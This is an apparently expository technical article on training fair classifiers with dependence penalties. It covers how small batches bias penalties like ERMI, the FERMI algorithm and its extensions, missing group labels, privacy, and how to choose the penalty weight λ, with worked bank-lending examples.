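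Small batches work well for the loss because it is an average over people. The average loss on a random batch may be too high or too low, but it and its gradient are unbiased, meaning their expected values are correct, so the errors tend to cancel over many steps. A dependence penalty instead takes averages for each group and then squares them, divides them or takes their logarithms, so the errors from different batches no longer cancel.

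### How a batch distorts the penalty

Lowy and colleagues penalise exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI), the same chi-squared divergence that Mary and colleagues used:

ERMI = Σⱼ Σᵣ pⱼᵣ² / (pⱼ pᵣ) − 1

Here pⱼᵣ is the share of people who belong to group r and receive outcome j, pⱼ is the share who receive outcome j, and pᵣ is the share who belong to group r. For the bank that approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, ERMI is 2 × 0.3²/0.25 + 2 × 0.2²/0.25 − 1 = 0.04.

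Putting each batch's own shares into this formula, the obvious way to train on batches, fails when a batch contains one person. That person's group makes up the whole batch, so pᵣ = 1 and pⱼᵣ = pⱼ. Each term reduces to pⱼ and the terms add up to 1, so ERMI is zero whatever the model predicts, and the penalty has no effect at any λ.

Larger batches have the opposite problem and tend to overestimate ERMI. Suppose yes-or-no decisions are independent of two groups, so the true ERMI is zero. In a batch of 32 people, approval rates will still differ between the groups by chance, and because ERMI is never negative, these errors don't cancel across batches. The batch estimate averages 1/31, or about 0.03, which is close to the unfair bank's true ERMI of 0.04. For that bank, the batch estimate would average about 0.07. The error grows with the number of categories. With m outcomes, k groups and n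 people, the estimate for independent data averages about (m − 1)(k − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0.45 for three outcomes and eight groups in a batch of 32.

A constant error would not matter, since it would not affect the gradient, but this one depends on the model. Take the squared gap between two groups' average scores. On a batch with 16 people from each group, its expected value is

true squared gap + (variance of scores in A)/16 + (variance of scores in B)/16

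If the true gap is 5 points and scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group, the first term is 0.0025 and the other two add up to 0.0078. Three quarters of the penalty then comes from the spread of scores within groups. Training can reduce this spread by giving everyone similar scores, which lowers accuracy without improving parity.

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) partially remedies this by drawing the same number of people from each group in every batch. The paper proves that this makes the gradient of its own penalty unbiased. The gradient is also unbiased for a plain difference between two group averages, but not for a squared difference, as the example with 16 people from each group shows.

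Requiring every batch to be fair would be too strict, because even a fair model gives unequal rates in a small sample. For already trained models that process people in small batches, *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) therefore lets individual batches exceed the fairness limit and controls the average violation over many batches.

Another approach uses batches of random size. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) tested one such algorithm, Stochastic Ghost, which was designed for constraints rather than penalties. It draws a large batch whose size is a random power of two, splits it in half, and combines results from the whole batch, the halves and a separate small batch to get an unbiased direction for the next step.

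### ERMI and Rényi correlation

The terms pⱼᵣ²/(pⱼ pᵣ) are the squared entries of the matrix Q, whose second singular value is the Rényi correlation. The squared entries of any matrix add up to the same total as its squared singular values. The largest singular value of Q is 1, so subtracting 1 leaves

ERMI = σ₂² + σ₃² + …

This is the upper bound on the squared Rényi correlation from the previous section. The two are equal if either variable has two values, as in the bank example, where 0.2² = 0.04. Lowy and colleagues state the equality for the correlation itself in their lemmas, but it holds for the square.

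ERMI is also never smaller than the mutual information, which is 0.020 for the bank. It also limits the difference between any group's approval rate and the overall rate to √ERMI divided by the smallest group's share. This limit is loose. For the bank it is 0.2/0.5, or 40 points, while the true difference is 10 points. If the smallest group makes up 10% of applicants, ERMI has to fall to 0.0001 before the limit reaches 10 points. Lowy and colleagues say the looseness doesn't matter in practice because a small ERMI is sufficient for a small difference, but a developer who has to report a particular gap still needs to measure it.

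As with the Rényi penalty, the shares come from average soft predictions, so ERMI is zero in the two-score case.

### How FERMI divides the penalty among people

Lowy and colleagues' algorithm, FERMI, relies on a way of writing ERMI as the solution to a maximisation problem:

ERMI = max over W of Σᵣ Σⱼ [ 2wᵣⱼ pⱼᵣ/√pᵣ − wᵣⱼ² pⱼ ] − 1

W is a matrix with one row per group and one column per outcome. Each entry appears in a quadratic with a single peak, at

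wᵣⱼ = pⱼᵣ / (pⱼ √pᵣ)

This is group r's share of the people who receive outcome j, divided by the square root of its share of everyone. For approvals at the bank, it is 0.6/√0.5 = 0.85 for group A and 0.4/√0.5 = 0.57 for group B. If approvals were independent of the group, both would be 0.71. W therefore shows how much can be inferred about a person's group from each decision. Putting the best values back into the formula gives 0.04 again.

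While W stays fixed, the formula no longer squares or divides anything that depends on the model. The group shares pᵣ come from the data and never change, and pⱼ and pⱼᵣ are plain averages over people. The penalty is therefore an average of one term per person:

ψᵢ = 2 Σⱼ wₛⱼ fᵢⱼ/√pₛ − Σᵣ Σⱼ wᵣⱼ² fᵢⱼ − 1

where fᵢⱼ is the model's probability of outcome j for person i, and s is that person's group. The average of ψᵢ over a random batch is unbiased for any batch size. Suppose W has its best values for the bank and the batch is a single applicant from group A. Raising that applicant's approval probability by 0.01 raises ψᵢ by 0.008. For an applicant from group B, it lowers ψᵢ by 0.008. Even a batch of one tells the program which way to move.

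The full algorithm is:

1. Calculate the group shares pᵣ from the whole data set, and set every entry of W to zero.
2. Draw a random batch.
3. Average the gradient of ℓᵢ + λψᵢ over the batch, where ℓᵢ is the person's prediction loss, and move θ a small step against it.
4. Change each wᵣⱼ by 2λη times the batch average of [ 1(sᵢ = r) fᵢⱼ/√pᵣ − wᵣⱼ fᵢⱼ ], where η is a step size and 1(sᵢ = r) is 1 for members of group r and 0 for others. This moves wᵣⱼ towards its best value. If W has become too large, shrink it to a fixed maximum size.
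5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the θ from a step chosen at random.

The size limit and the random choice of θ are included for the proof. Lowy and colleagues got good results without the limit, and developers would normally keep the last θ.

FERMI resembles adversarial debiasing, with W as the adversary. In the bank example, W consists of four numbers, each with one best value. W also carries information from earlier batches into the current step. But it can lag behind changes in the model, so the theory requires much smaller steps for θ than for W.

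### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem covers the penalised objective on the training data. It assumes that the loss and the predicted probabilities change smoothly with θ, that every group appears in the data, and that each outcome's overall probability never falls below a fixed positive number during training. Under these assumptions, FERMI finds a point where the expected gradient is no larger than ε after a number of single-person gradient calculations proportional to 1/ε⁵. This holds for any batch size, including one. Without the last assumption, the algorithm still converges, but the number of calculations is proportional to 1/ε⁸.

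The bound is a poor predictor of training time, since making the tolerance ten times smaller raises it by a factor of 100,000. It also rises as λ grows and as the smallest group shrinks. As with the Rényi penalty, the classifier at a point with a small gradient may be neither accurate nor fair.

The smoothness assumption excludes many neural networks. A common component, the ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. One of the networks in Lowy and colleagues' own experiments uses ReLUs. Kliachkin and colleagues know of no constraint-based method with a guarantee for such networks either.

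The second theorem concerns new people from the same population. It applies to a version of FERMI that uses each person's record only once, and it requires the records to be independent draws from that population. If there are enough records, the result is nearly stationary for the objective on the whole population, again at a rate of 1/ε⁵. The theorem does not specify how many records are enough, and it does not cover the usual practice of going through the data many times.

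### Results on small batches

Lowy and colleagues included a deliberately crude baseline that takes an ordinary classifier and, with probability p, replaces each decision with the most common label, which is a low income in the Adult census data. An ordinary classifier with 14% error and a 17-point parity gap would have about 19% error and an 8.5-point gap at p = 0.5. At p = 1, the gap is zero and the error is about 24%. These results require no penalty, so a fairness method has to beat them to be worth using.

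The main test used logistic regression on Adult with batches of 1 to 64 people. It compared FERMI with the penalty from *Rényi Fair Inference*, Mary and colleagues' estimate of ERMI, and a penalty based on kernel density estimation. FERMI had the best trade-off curve at every batch size, and with batches of four it did almost as well as with the full data set. With batches of one, none of the other methods beat the crude baseline, as expected, since their penalties need several people to make a comparison. In a separate test with batches of 128, FERMI converged but Mary and colleagues' method did not.

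FERMI also did better than the other methods when all of them used the full data set. With two outcomes and two groups, FERMI, the Rényi penalty and Mary and colleagues' method have the same underlying objective. Lowy and colleagues credit the way they estimate this objective from a sample, but on a full data set FERMI's estimate is the same squared correlation that the Rényi penalty uses, apart from a constant factor that λ can absorb. Differences in tuning or stopping time are a more likely cause. The Adult results also have no confidence intervals.

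Lowy and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect toxic comments on social media. Without a penalty, the network wrongly flagged more harmless comments in the Muslim and Jewish group than in the Christian group. FERMI performed about as well as the MMD penalty of Prost and colleagues with batches of 128, and achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness with batches of 16.

A third test was to predict whether a US community has a high, medium or low rate of violent crime, and it involved up to 18 yes-or-no attributes at once. At any fixed level of unfairness, FERMI had the lowest error, and its lead grew with the number of attributes. However, 18 attributes define 262,144 possible groups, and the data set has only about 2,000 communities. Most groups must therefore be empty, and a rate calculated from one or two communities is weak evidence of how the model would treat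 others like them.

The clearest effect of batch size came from a task unrelated to fairness. Each digit in a set of training images had its own colour, while the test images were black and white. A network that learned the colours instead of the shapes got about 80% of the test images wrong. FERMI, with colour as the sensitive attribute, reduced the error to about 30%. With batches of 64, its error was more than 20 points below that of the other penalties, and it beat them even when they used batches of over 1,000. The batch problem is severe with ten digits and ten colours because, by the formula above, even predictions independent of colour would have an apparent ERMI of about 1.3 in a batch of 64.

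### When group labels are missing

Many organisations know the sex or race of only some of their customers. To imitate this, Lowy and colleagues deleted 90% of the sex labels in Adult at random, leaving labels for about 3,000 people, and calculated the penalty from those people alone. FERMI did slightly worse than it did with all the labels. The other methods barely beat the crude baseline.

This works because the remaining people are a random sample, so their average ψᵢ is still unbiased. In real datasets, however, values are often missing for a reason. Suppose half of the bank's applicants in group A state their group, whether or not the bank approves them. In group B, half of the approved applicants do so, but only a quarter of the rejected ones. Among people whose group is known, the approval rate in group A is still 60%, but in group B it rises from 40% to 57% (100 out of 175). The penalty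 then responds to a gap of 3 points when the real gap is 20, and collecting more data in the same way would not correct the error.

Why labels are missing therefore matters more than how many are missing. If the groups differ only in how often they answer, each group's approval rate among those who answer remains correct, and a penalty of zero still means the groups' average predictions are equal. If answering depends on recorded features such as age, a developer can give more weight to the kinds of people who seldom answer. If it depends on something the bank never recorded, the developer cannot correct the error from the data alone. Lowy and colleagues tested only labels deleted at random.

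Lowy and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by setting a random 10% of the training labels to the same value. FERMI still had the best trade-off, but none of the methods could reduce unfairness as far as before.

### Other divergences and changing populations

ERMI is an f-divergence, a measure that compares two distributions by averaging a function f of the ratio between them. *f-FERM* (Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn, 2023) extended FERMI's approach to the whole family of f-divergences. It also writes the penalty as a maximum over a small matrix, which makes it an average over people. ERMI corresponds to f(t) = (t − 1)², and f(t) = t ln t gives mutual information, so a developer can train with a mutual information penalty on very small batches. Guaranteed convergence is slower for the general family, at 1/ε⁸ steps compared with 1/ε⁵ for ERMI.

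In tests on Adult, the new method still performed well with batches as small as two, while the results of older penalties became much worse. The choice of divergence made little difference when sex was the only sensitive attribute, but results varied more between divergences when the attributes were sex and race and the batch size was eight. Only mutual information improved both fairness and accuracy at low λ. No divergence was best in every case, and Baharlouei and colleagues suggest choosing one by testing on held-out data.

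They also considered models that move to a new population. A classifier may satisfy parity in California and violate it in Texas. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, had already adapted ERMI to this problem, and *f-FERM* extends the idea to other divergences. Instead of penalising dependence in the training data, the program penalises the highest dependence that could occur if the shares in the data changed by up to a chosen amount δ. There are two versions:

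- For small changes, the program estimates the worst case from the slope of the divergence. Each step has to run the model on the whole data set to get the shares, but calculates the gradient in θ from a small batch.
- For large changes, it adds δ to every joint share and subtracts δ from every product of marginals. The results no longer add up to 1, so this describes something worse than any real population.

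Baharlouei and colleagues first tested both versions by reversing the recorded sex of up to 20% of people in the Adult dataset. At 80% test accuracy, both had smaller parity gaps than the rival methods, and the version for small changes had the smallest. They then trained models on census data from California or Texas and tested them in all 50 states. The version for large changes preserved fairness better, while the version for small changes was more accurate. The developer has to choose δ in advance, usually without knowing how different the new population will be.

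### Keeping group membership private

A model trained with a fairness penalty can leak the sensitive attributes of people in its training data. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta, 2022) addresses this with differential privacy. Under this guarantee, changing one person's recorded group can change the probability of any particular trained model only by a limited factor, plus a small allowance. A privacy budget of 1 permits a factor of e, about 2.7.

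Their algorithm, DP-FERMI, adds random noise to the penalty's gradient in step 3 and to the change in W in step 4. This protects only the sensitive attribute, and protecting all features requires more noise. The algorithm also needs more noise when the smallest group is smaller, because each member then has more influence on the penalty. The convergence proof gives an upper bound on the gradient's expected squared size, but does not show that the gradient becomes arbitrarily small. The bound is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, divided by the product of the privacy budget and the number of people. Halving the budget doubles the bound, and using 100 times as many parameters makes it ten times as high.

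On four tabular data sets, with privacy budgets from 0.5 to 9, DP-FERMI had better trade-offs than earlier private methods at every level tested. At equal accuracy, its parity results were on average about 80% better than those of one main rival. A larger test used a network with 1.6 million parameters to sort photographs of faces into nine age groups, with race as a five-valued attribute. DP-FERMI trained stably, while its rivals mostly gave every photograph the same label. This shows that the algorithm can train a network of that size, but the test used budgets from 10 to 100, where the formal privacy protection is slight. Even a budget of 10 allows a change in one person's sensitive data to alter the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000.

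### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

Developers often fine-tune a large model on their own data, using small batches because the model fills most of the memory. A small batch can miss a small group entirely, which causes problems even before the penalty adds its own. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) penalises the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. In its data, 4.3% of patients are Hispanic, so about a quarter of random batches of 32 would contain none.

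Recent work on medical models mostly uses mutual information. *FairEnc* (2026), another model for detecting glaucoma, combines a mutual information penalty with an adversary. It first represents each image with a fixed-size dictionary, because the distribution of continuous image features is hard to estimate.

*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model that writes reports on chest X-rays. It uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original language model unchanged. A small classifier learns to predict a patient's age group, sex and race from the model's internal features. The penalty is the average log-probability that the classifier gives to patients' true groups, minus the same average when it receives another patient's features instead. If the features contain no information about the group, the two averages are equal.

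The classifier has the same role as W in FERMI. While the classifier is fixed, the penalty is an average over patients and pairs of patients, so a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. But there is no proof that training converges. A weak classifier also makes the penalty too small, as a weak adversary does.

Bhosale and colleagues evaluated the reports with scores that divide quality by 1 plus the gap between groups. Their model had the best result on 7 of the 12 scores for the main data set, and beat an adversarial method on all 12. A worse model can score higher on these measures if its gap is smaller. For example, a quality of 20 with a gap of 1 and a quality of 15 with a gap of 0.5 both give 10. On a second set of X-rays, however, their model also had the highest overall quality.

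The method needs demographic labels, and Bhosale and colleagues removed every record without them. If the patients with missing labels differ from the rest, the penalty does not account for those differences, as in the bank example. The method also requires access to the model's internal features. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* notes that researchers have applied fair training to language models whose weights are public, by fine-tuning the model, its prompts or its last layer. Customers who can only send queries to a closed model cannot add a penalty to its training.

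## Setting the penalty weight and reading the trade-off curve

Every method so far requires the developer to choose the penalty weight λ. Developers usually train models at several values and plot each model's error against its fairness gap, which gives a trade-off curve. The curve's shape depends on the data and the model, but one simple case has an exact solution, and measured curves often resemble that solution.

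### A case with an exact solution

Suppose a bank scores applicants using squared loss, and its two groups are equal in size. Its most accurate model gives group A an average score 0.2 higher than group B. The penalty is λ × gap², and the bank may move all the scores in a group up or down by the same amount. The best compromise follows in four steps:

1. The most accurate score is the average outcome among people with the same features. Moving it by d in either direction adds d² to the expected loss.
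2. The cheapest way to narrow the gap from 0.2 to g is to lower group A's scores by (0.2 − g)/2 and raise group B's by the same amount.
3. The added loss is therefore (0.2 − g)²/4.
4. The bank minimises (0.2 − g)²/4 + λg², and the slope of this sum is zero at g = 0.2/(1 + 4λ).

| λ | Gap | Added loss | Share of the cost of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 25% |
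| 1 | 0.04 | 0.0064 | 64% |
| Infinity | 0 | 0.0100 | 100% |

Halving the gap adds only a quarter as much loss as closing it, because the added loss grows with the square of the shift. Removing the last percentage point adds 39 times as much loss as removing the first. This is a good reason to stop short of exact parity, unless a law or regulator requires it.

With a squared penalty, the gap never reaches zero at any finite λ. If the bank penalised λ × gap instead, the solution would be g = 0.2 − 2λ, and the gap would close at λ = 0.1.

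### What λ means for yes-or-no decisions

For decisions, λ works as a shift in the approval threshold. In 2018 Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson showed how to rewrite an approximate fairness requirement as a penalty term. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, restate this result and give the best possible decision rule for each λ. Suppose the bank minimises its error rate plus λ times group A's lead in approvals, again with equal groups. The rule is then:

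- in group A, approve anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.5 + λ
- in group B, approve anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.5 − λ

At λ = 0.1 the thresholds are 60% and 40%. (On Song and colleagues' scale, this λ would be 0.2.) The rule also explains why small reductions in the gap lower accuracy only slightly. The first applicants whose decisions change have a probability of repaying close to 50%, so the bank's original decisions about them were almost as likely to be wrong as the new ones. Rejecting someone with a 51% chance of repaying adds only 0.02 expected errors, compared with 0.2 for someone with a 60% chance.

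If the bank can't use group membership when it decides, the shift depends on how strongly an applicant's features indicate their group. For someone whose features imply an 80% chance of belonging to group A, the threshold at λ = 0.1 is 56%. For equal opportunity, the shift is also proportional to the applicant's probability of repaying, since that condition covers only applicants who repay.

This formula penalises only group A's lead over group B, so if λ is too large, the classifier moves past parity and favours group B. Penalising the absolute or squared gap avoids this.

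Gradient training replaces both error counts with smooth losses, which may put an upper limit on λ. Song and colleagues' objective subtracts λ times a second loss, which measures how badly the score predicts the group. If that loss can grow without bound, a large λ gives an objective with no minimum. For an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying, raising an already high score by another unit adds about 0.05 to the expected logistic loss, so if the subtracted term grew by more than 0.05 per unit, training would push the score to infinity. A penalty on the gap in average probabilities puts no such limit on λ, because that gap cannot exceed 1. Song and colleagues also prove that the smooth objective leads to the right decisions only if the slopes of the two losses satisfy certain conditions at the decision boundary.

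### Penalties and limits

A developer can cap the gap with a constraint instead of penalising it. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, argue that the two approaches suit different applications and regulations. The four-fifths rule, for example, sets a limit but does not specify how much accuracy a bank should give up to meet it.

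In the solved case the two approaches give the same models, and a limit of 0.10 on the gap corresponds to λ = 0.25. Nakamoto and colleagues point out that every penalised model also solves some constrained problem. Suppose the best model at some λ has a gap of 8 points. If another model had a lower loss and a gap of 8 points or less, it would have a lower penalised objective, so the first model could not have been the best.

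Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, prove a related result for a lender that decides what share of each group to accept at each credit score. The lender maximises its profit minus λ times a convex function of the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, or their true positive rates. The best policy always sets a score threshold for each group. At λ = 0 it maximises profit, and as λ grows, it approaches the policy that equalises the chosen rate exactly. The path between these two policies is continuous because the lender may accept a random fraction of the applicants whose scores are exactly at the threshold.

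### Models that no λ selects

Without that kind of randomness, a penalty can miss useful models. Suppose training can produce only these three, and the bank must use one of them for everyone:

| Model | Error | Parity gap | Best when the penalty is λ × gap | Best when the penalty is λ × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 14% | 20 points | λ below 0.2 | λ below 0.90 |
| Middle | 16.5% | 11 points | never | λ from 0.90 to 1.24 |
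| Parity | 18% | 0 | λ above 0.2 | λ above 1.24 |

With the plain gap as the penalty, the middle model beats the accurate model only if λ is above 0.28 and beats the parity model only if λ is below 0.14, so no λ lets it beat both. On a graph of error against gap, a straight line from the accurate model to the parity model passes through 15.8% error at a gap of 11 points, and the middle model lies above that line. Minimising a weighted sum of error and gap can only pick out points where the curve bulges towards zero error and zero gap.

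The middle model is still worth having because neither of the other two dominates it. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) says that one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A bank with a limit of 12 points would want the middle model, since the only alternative within the limit makes more errors.

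A developer can recognise such a hole in the curve when two nearby values of λ give very different gaps and no value between them gives an intermediate gap. Padh and colleagues mention earlier work that finds λ by binary search, repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. The search relies on a proof that the relaxed fairness measure changes continuously with λ, which requires strong conditions on the classifier. In the three-model example, the search would converge on λ = 0.2, where the gap jumps from 20 points to zero.

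One remedy is to square the gap in the penalty. The middle model is then the best choice for some λ, although the squared penalty would also fail if the dent in the curve were deeper. Another is to choose between models at random, which is similar to how the crude baseline from the section on small batches works. If the bank used the accurate model for a random 55% of applicants and the parity model for the rest, it would do better than the middle model, with an 11-point gap and 15.8% error. But few banks would want to defend denying some applicants a loan because of a random draw.

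Padh and colleagues' algorithm avoids a fixed λ. At each step, it calculates the gradient of each objective and divides it by that objective's value at the start of training. It then looks for a mixture of these gradients that lowers all the objectives at once, and stops when there is none. It can stop in a dent in the trade-off curve that a weighted sum would miss. However, it does not aim for a particular fairness gap, so the developer still has to choose among the resulting models.

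### Training to a stated limit

A limit of 12 points on the gap would pick the middle model directly. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, train neural networks and logistic regressions this way. They set a budget τ for the squared gap in average probabilities and let the program adjust λ. If g = gap² − τ is the amount over budget, each step lowers

loss + λg + (μ/2) max(0, g)²

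After each pass through the data, the program adds g to λ without letting λ drop below zero. It doubles μ if the model is still over budget and the excess is more than a quarter of what it was one pass earlier. After the last pass, it keeps the model with the lowest validation loss among those that meet the budget on validation data.

The last term of the objective is useful for curves with holes, where adjusting λ alone may never produce the desired model. The μ term penalizes only models that exceed the budget, so a large μ rules out the accurate model without favouring the parity model over the middle one.

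*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* instead builds the limit into the network. A final layer replaces each batch of predictions with the closest batch that meets the limit, and the gradients pass through this layer during training. One test involved predicting employees' hourly wages, with conditions on five yes-or-no attributes, such as sex and being aged 50 or over. Average predictions had to match average wages almost exactly in both groups for each attribute, which makes ten conditions:

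| Method | Conditions met | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |
| Fairness layer | 10 of 10 | 0.0834 |

Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 increased the error by 12% without meeting any more conditions. Raising it from 1 to 100 met the remaining nine conditions with almost no further increase in error. A developer who stopped at λ = 1 would have accepted nearly all of the added error without meeting the limit.

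### Choosing λ from data

For a developer who uses a penalty, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Train with λ = 0 and with values such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. Extend the range until the gap stops shrinking or the model gives nearly everyone the same decision.
2. Repeat each training run with several random seeds, which change the starting parameters and the order of the data.
3. Measure error and gap on validation data, which the program does not train on, and discard any setting that another one dominates.
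4. Choose λ by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Measure the chosen model once on test data that played no part in the choice.

The solved case shows why the grid should be logarithmic. With λ = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, the gap would fall from 20 points to 4 between the first two values and then slowly to 0.5, so most of the curve would have no points. The seven values in step 1 give gaps of about 19, 18, 14, 9, 4, 1.5 and 0.5 points. Repeated seeds matter because the same λ can produce quite different models, especially with an adversary.

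If there is a stated limit on unfairness, the obvious rule is to choose the smallest λ that meets it on validation data. *Differentiable Optimization Layers* used this rule as a baseline on 32 artificial data sets, with a limit of 0.05 on the gap in average predictions. With large batches, the chosen models exceeded the limit in 11 cases. The gap was about seven times the limit or more in seven of those cases, including four where it was over 15 times the limit.

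Part of the problem is that the rule tends to select models whose measured gap is low by chance. Suppose the validation data contain 500 people from each group, and about half of each group gets approved. The measured gap then has a standard deviation of 3.2 points from chance alone, so a model with a true gap of 8 points would pass a limit of 5 about one time in six. Trying more values of λ and more seeds makes it more likely that some model passes by luck. Setting the validation limit below the real one reduces this risk. Gaps of 15 times the limit probably have another cause, such as overfitting.

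The rule can also fail by making λ too large. In the same paper's tests on photographs of faces, the limits on the difference in average scores were only 0.001 and 0.0001. Under these limits, the rule produced weights so large that the models recognised smiles with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The same network with a fairness layer reached 92%. Setting a limit far below what anyone could notice or measure therefore risks a large loss of accuracy.

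Some organisations know how much accuracy they can give up but have no fairness limit to meet. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) choose the fairest setting whose validation accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the unpenalised model's. Their framework combines up to eight fairness measures, which parties such as civil rights groups and public safety advocates can weight differently. The tolerance is easy to explain to these parties, but the rule gives up all 5 points if losing the last one improves fairness even slightly.

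### A weighted score for kidney patients

Nakamoto and colleagues chose their penalty weights with a score that combines accuracy and fairness. They were predicting which patients with chronic kidney disease would develop kidney failure, which requires dialysis or a transplant. Their data covered 67,901 high-risk patients in US primary care, of whom 2,817 developed kidney failure in 2019. Since missing a patient who will develop kidney failure does more harm than a false alarm, they penalised differences in true positive rates between groups. They used white patients as the reference group and set separate penalty weights for Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients.

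Their method turns these penalties into weights on individual patients, so ordinary logistic regression software can train the model. Only patients who develop kidney failure get a new weight. With λ = 0.1 for all three groups, a Black patient among them counts about 2.4 times as much as without the penalty, and a white patient about 0.4 times as much. The useful range of λ ends well below 1, because if λ exceeds roughly 0.17 for all three groups, the white patient's weight turns negative and the method relabels that person as someone who stayed healthy.

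To choose the weights, Nakamoto and colleagues drew random sets of λ values on a logarithmic scale and tested each set with five-fold cross-validation. This splits the data into five parts and measures each part with a model trained on the other four. They picked the set with the lowest value of

α × (remaining share of unfairness) + (1 − α) × (accuracy lost) / (unpenalised accuracy − 0.5)

Unfairness here means how far a group's true positive rate falls below that of white patients, or zero if the group's rate is higher. The researchers combined the three groups' values in three ways: an average weighted by group size, an average with equal weights, and the maximum. The user chooses α between 0 and 1.

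The score favours fairness at α = 0.5. The unpenalised model was 95% accurate, so the accuracy term reaches 1 only after accuracy falls by 45 percentage points. Removing all unfairness therefore counts as much as 45 points of accuracy at α = 0.5, and still counts as much as 5 points at α = 0.1. A user who wants a particular trade-off has to calculate the matching α from the formula.

These are some of the results, with unfairness in percentage points:

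| Model | Accuracy | True positive rate | Black | Asian | Hispanic non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 38% | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| Weighted by group size, every α | 95% | 39% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Equal weights, α up to 0.6 | 95% | 32% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Equal weights, α from 0.7 | 90% | 31% | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Largest value, α = 0.1 | 95% | 27% | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The model weighted by group size cut average unfairness by 85% without noticeably reducing accuracy. The study's text attributes this result to equal weights, but the rest of the table contradicts that. The method of combining groups mattered more than α. Asian patients made up only 2% of the sample, so weighting by size left most of their disadvantage in place. The other scores reduced it, but by finding fewer patients overall.

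Small numbers weaken these results. Only about 100 Asian patients developed kidney failure, or 20 in each fifth of the data, so chance shifts their measured true positive rate by about 10 points. This may explain why equal weights with a high α gave a model with lower accuracy and higher average unfairness than equal weights with a low α. The unpenalised model's reported true positive rates were 38% for Black, 40% for Hispanic non-white, 19% for Asian and 38% for white patients. On those figures only Asian patients were at a disadvantage, which is hard to reconcile with the gaps of 6 and 8 points for the other two minority groups. Accuracy is also a weak guide here, because a model that never predicted kidney failure would be 96% accurate.

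Nakamoto and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated repetitions and found that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness depended on group size. At α = 0.5 and with three moderately large groups, unfairness fell by 8 points and accuracy by 3. When all the groups were small, both fell by 7 points.

### Why λ does not carry over

Changing the measure of dependence, or even just the form of the penalty, requires a new search for λ. In the solved case, λ = 0.05 on the plain gap has the same effect as λ = 0.25 on the squared gap. Some programs also average the loss over people, while others sum it. With 10,000 people, the sum is 10,000 times the average, so λ has to grow by the same factor unless the program also sums the penalty. Padh and colleagues reduce such differences by dividing each objective by its starting value, but an untrained model may treat the groups almost equally, and dividing by the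 resulting near-zero value would inflate the fairness term.

The gap also depends on group sizes. If one group made up 10% of applicants in the solved case, narrowing the gap would add less error overall, because the bank could do it mostly by changing the scores of the few people in that group. At λ = 0.25 the gap would then be 5.3 points instead of 10.

Data sets differ most in how much of the useful information also reveals the group. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, derive the resulting loss of accuracy for linear regression. Suppose a feature has variance 1 within each of two equal-sized groups, and the outcome is the feature plus noise of variance 1. If the groups have the same average, the feature explains 50% of the variation in the outcome, and removing group differences changes nothing. If the averages differ by 2, removing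 the difference cuts the explained share from 67% to 33%. If they differ by 4, the share falls from 83% to 17%.

Lin and Booth found the same effect with a correlation penalty on logistic regression. They simulated 1,000 people with three yes-or-no features, two of which were related to the group. When the outcome depended mostly on one of those two, the error ranged from about 10% to 30% as λ rose from 0 to 3. When it depended mostly on the feature unrelated to the group, the error stayed between about 18% and 25%. The same λ can therefore add little error in one data set and a lot in another.

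### Curves measured in 2025 and 2026

Lin and Booth report results on real data at λ = 0.3. On Adult, accuracy fell from 85.6% without a penalty to 83.7%, and the equalised-odds gap fell from 4.6 points to 2.5. On COMPAS, accuracy hardly changed, from 68.1% to 67.8%, while the gap fell from 24.2 points to 13.0. The accuracy loss on Adult is uncertain because accuracy varied by 3.9 points between random splits, about twice the apparent loss. The method is designed for data without group labels, so the penalty acted on groups that a statistical model had inferred from other features. That model was only moderately good. Given one person from each group, it would rank them correctly 70% of the time on Adult and 62% on COMPAS, compared with 50% for guessing.

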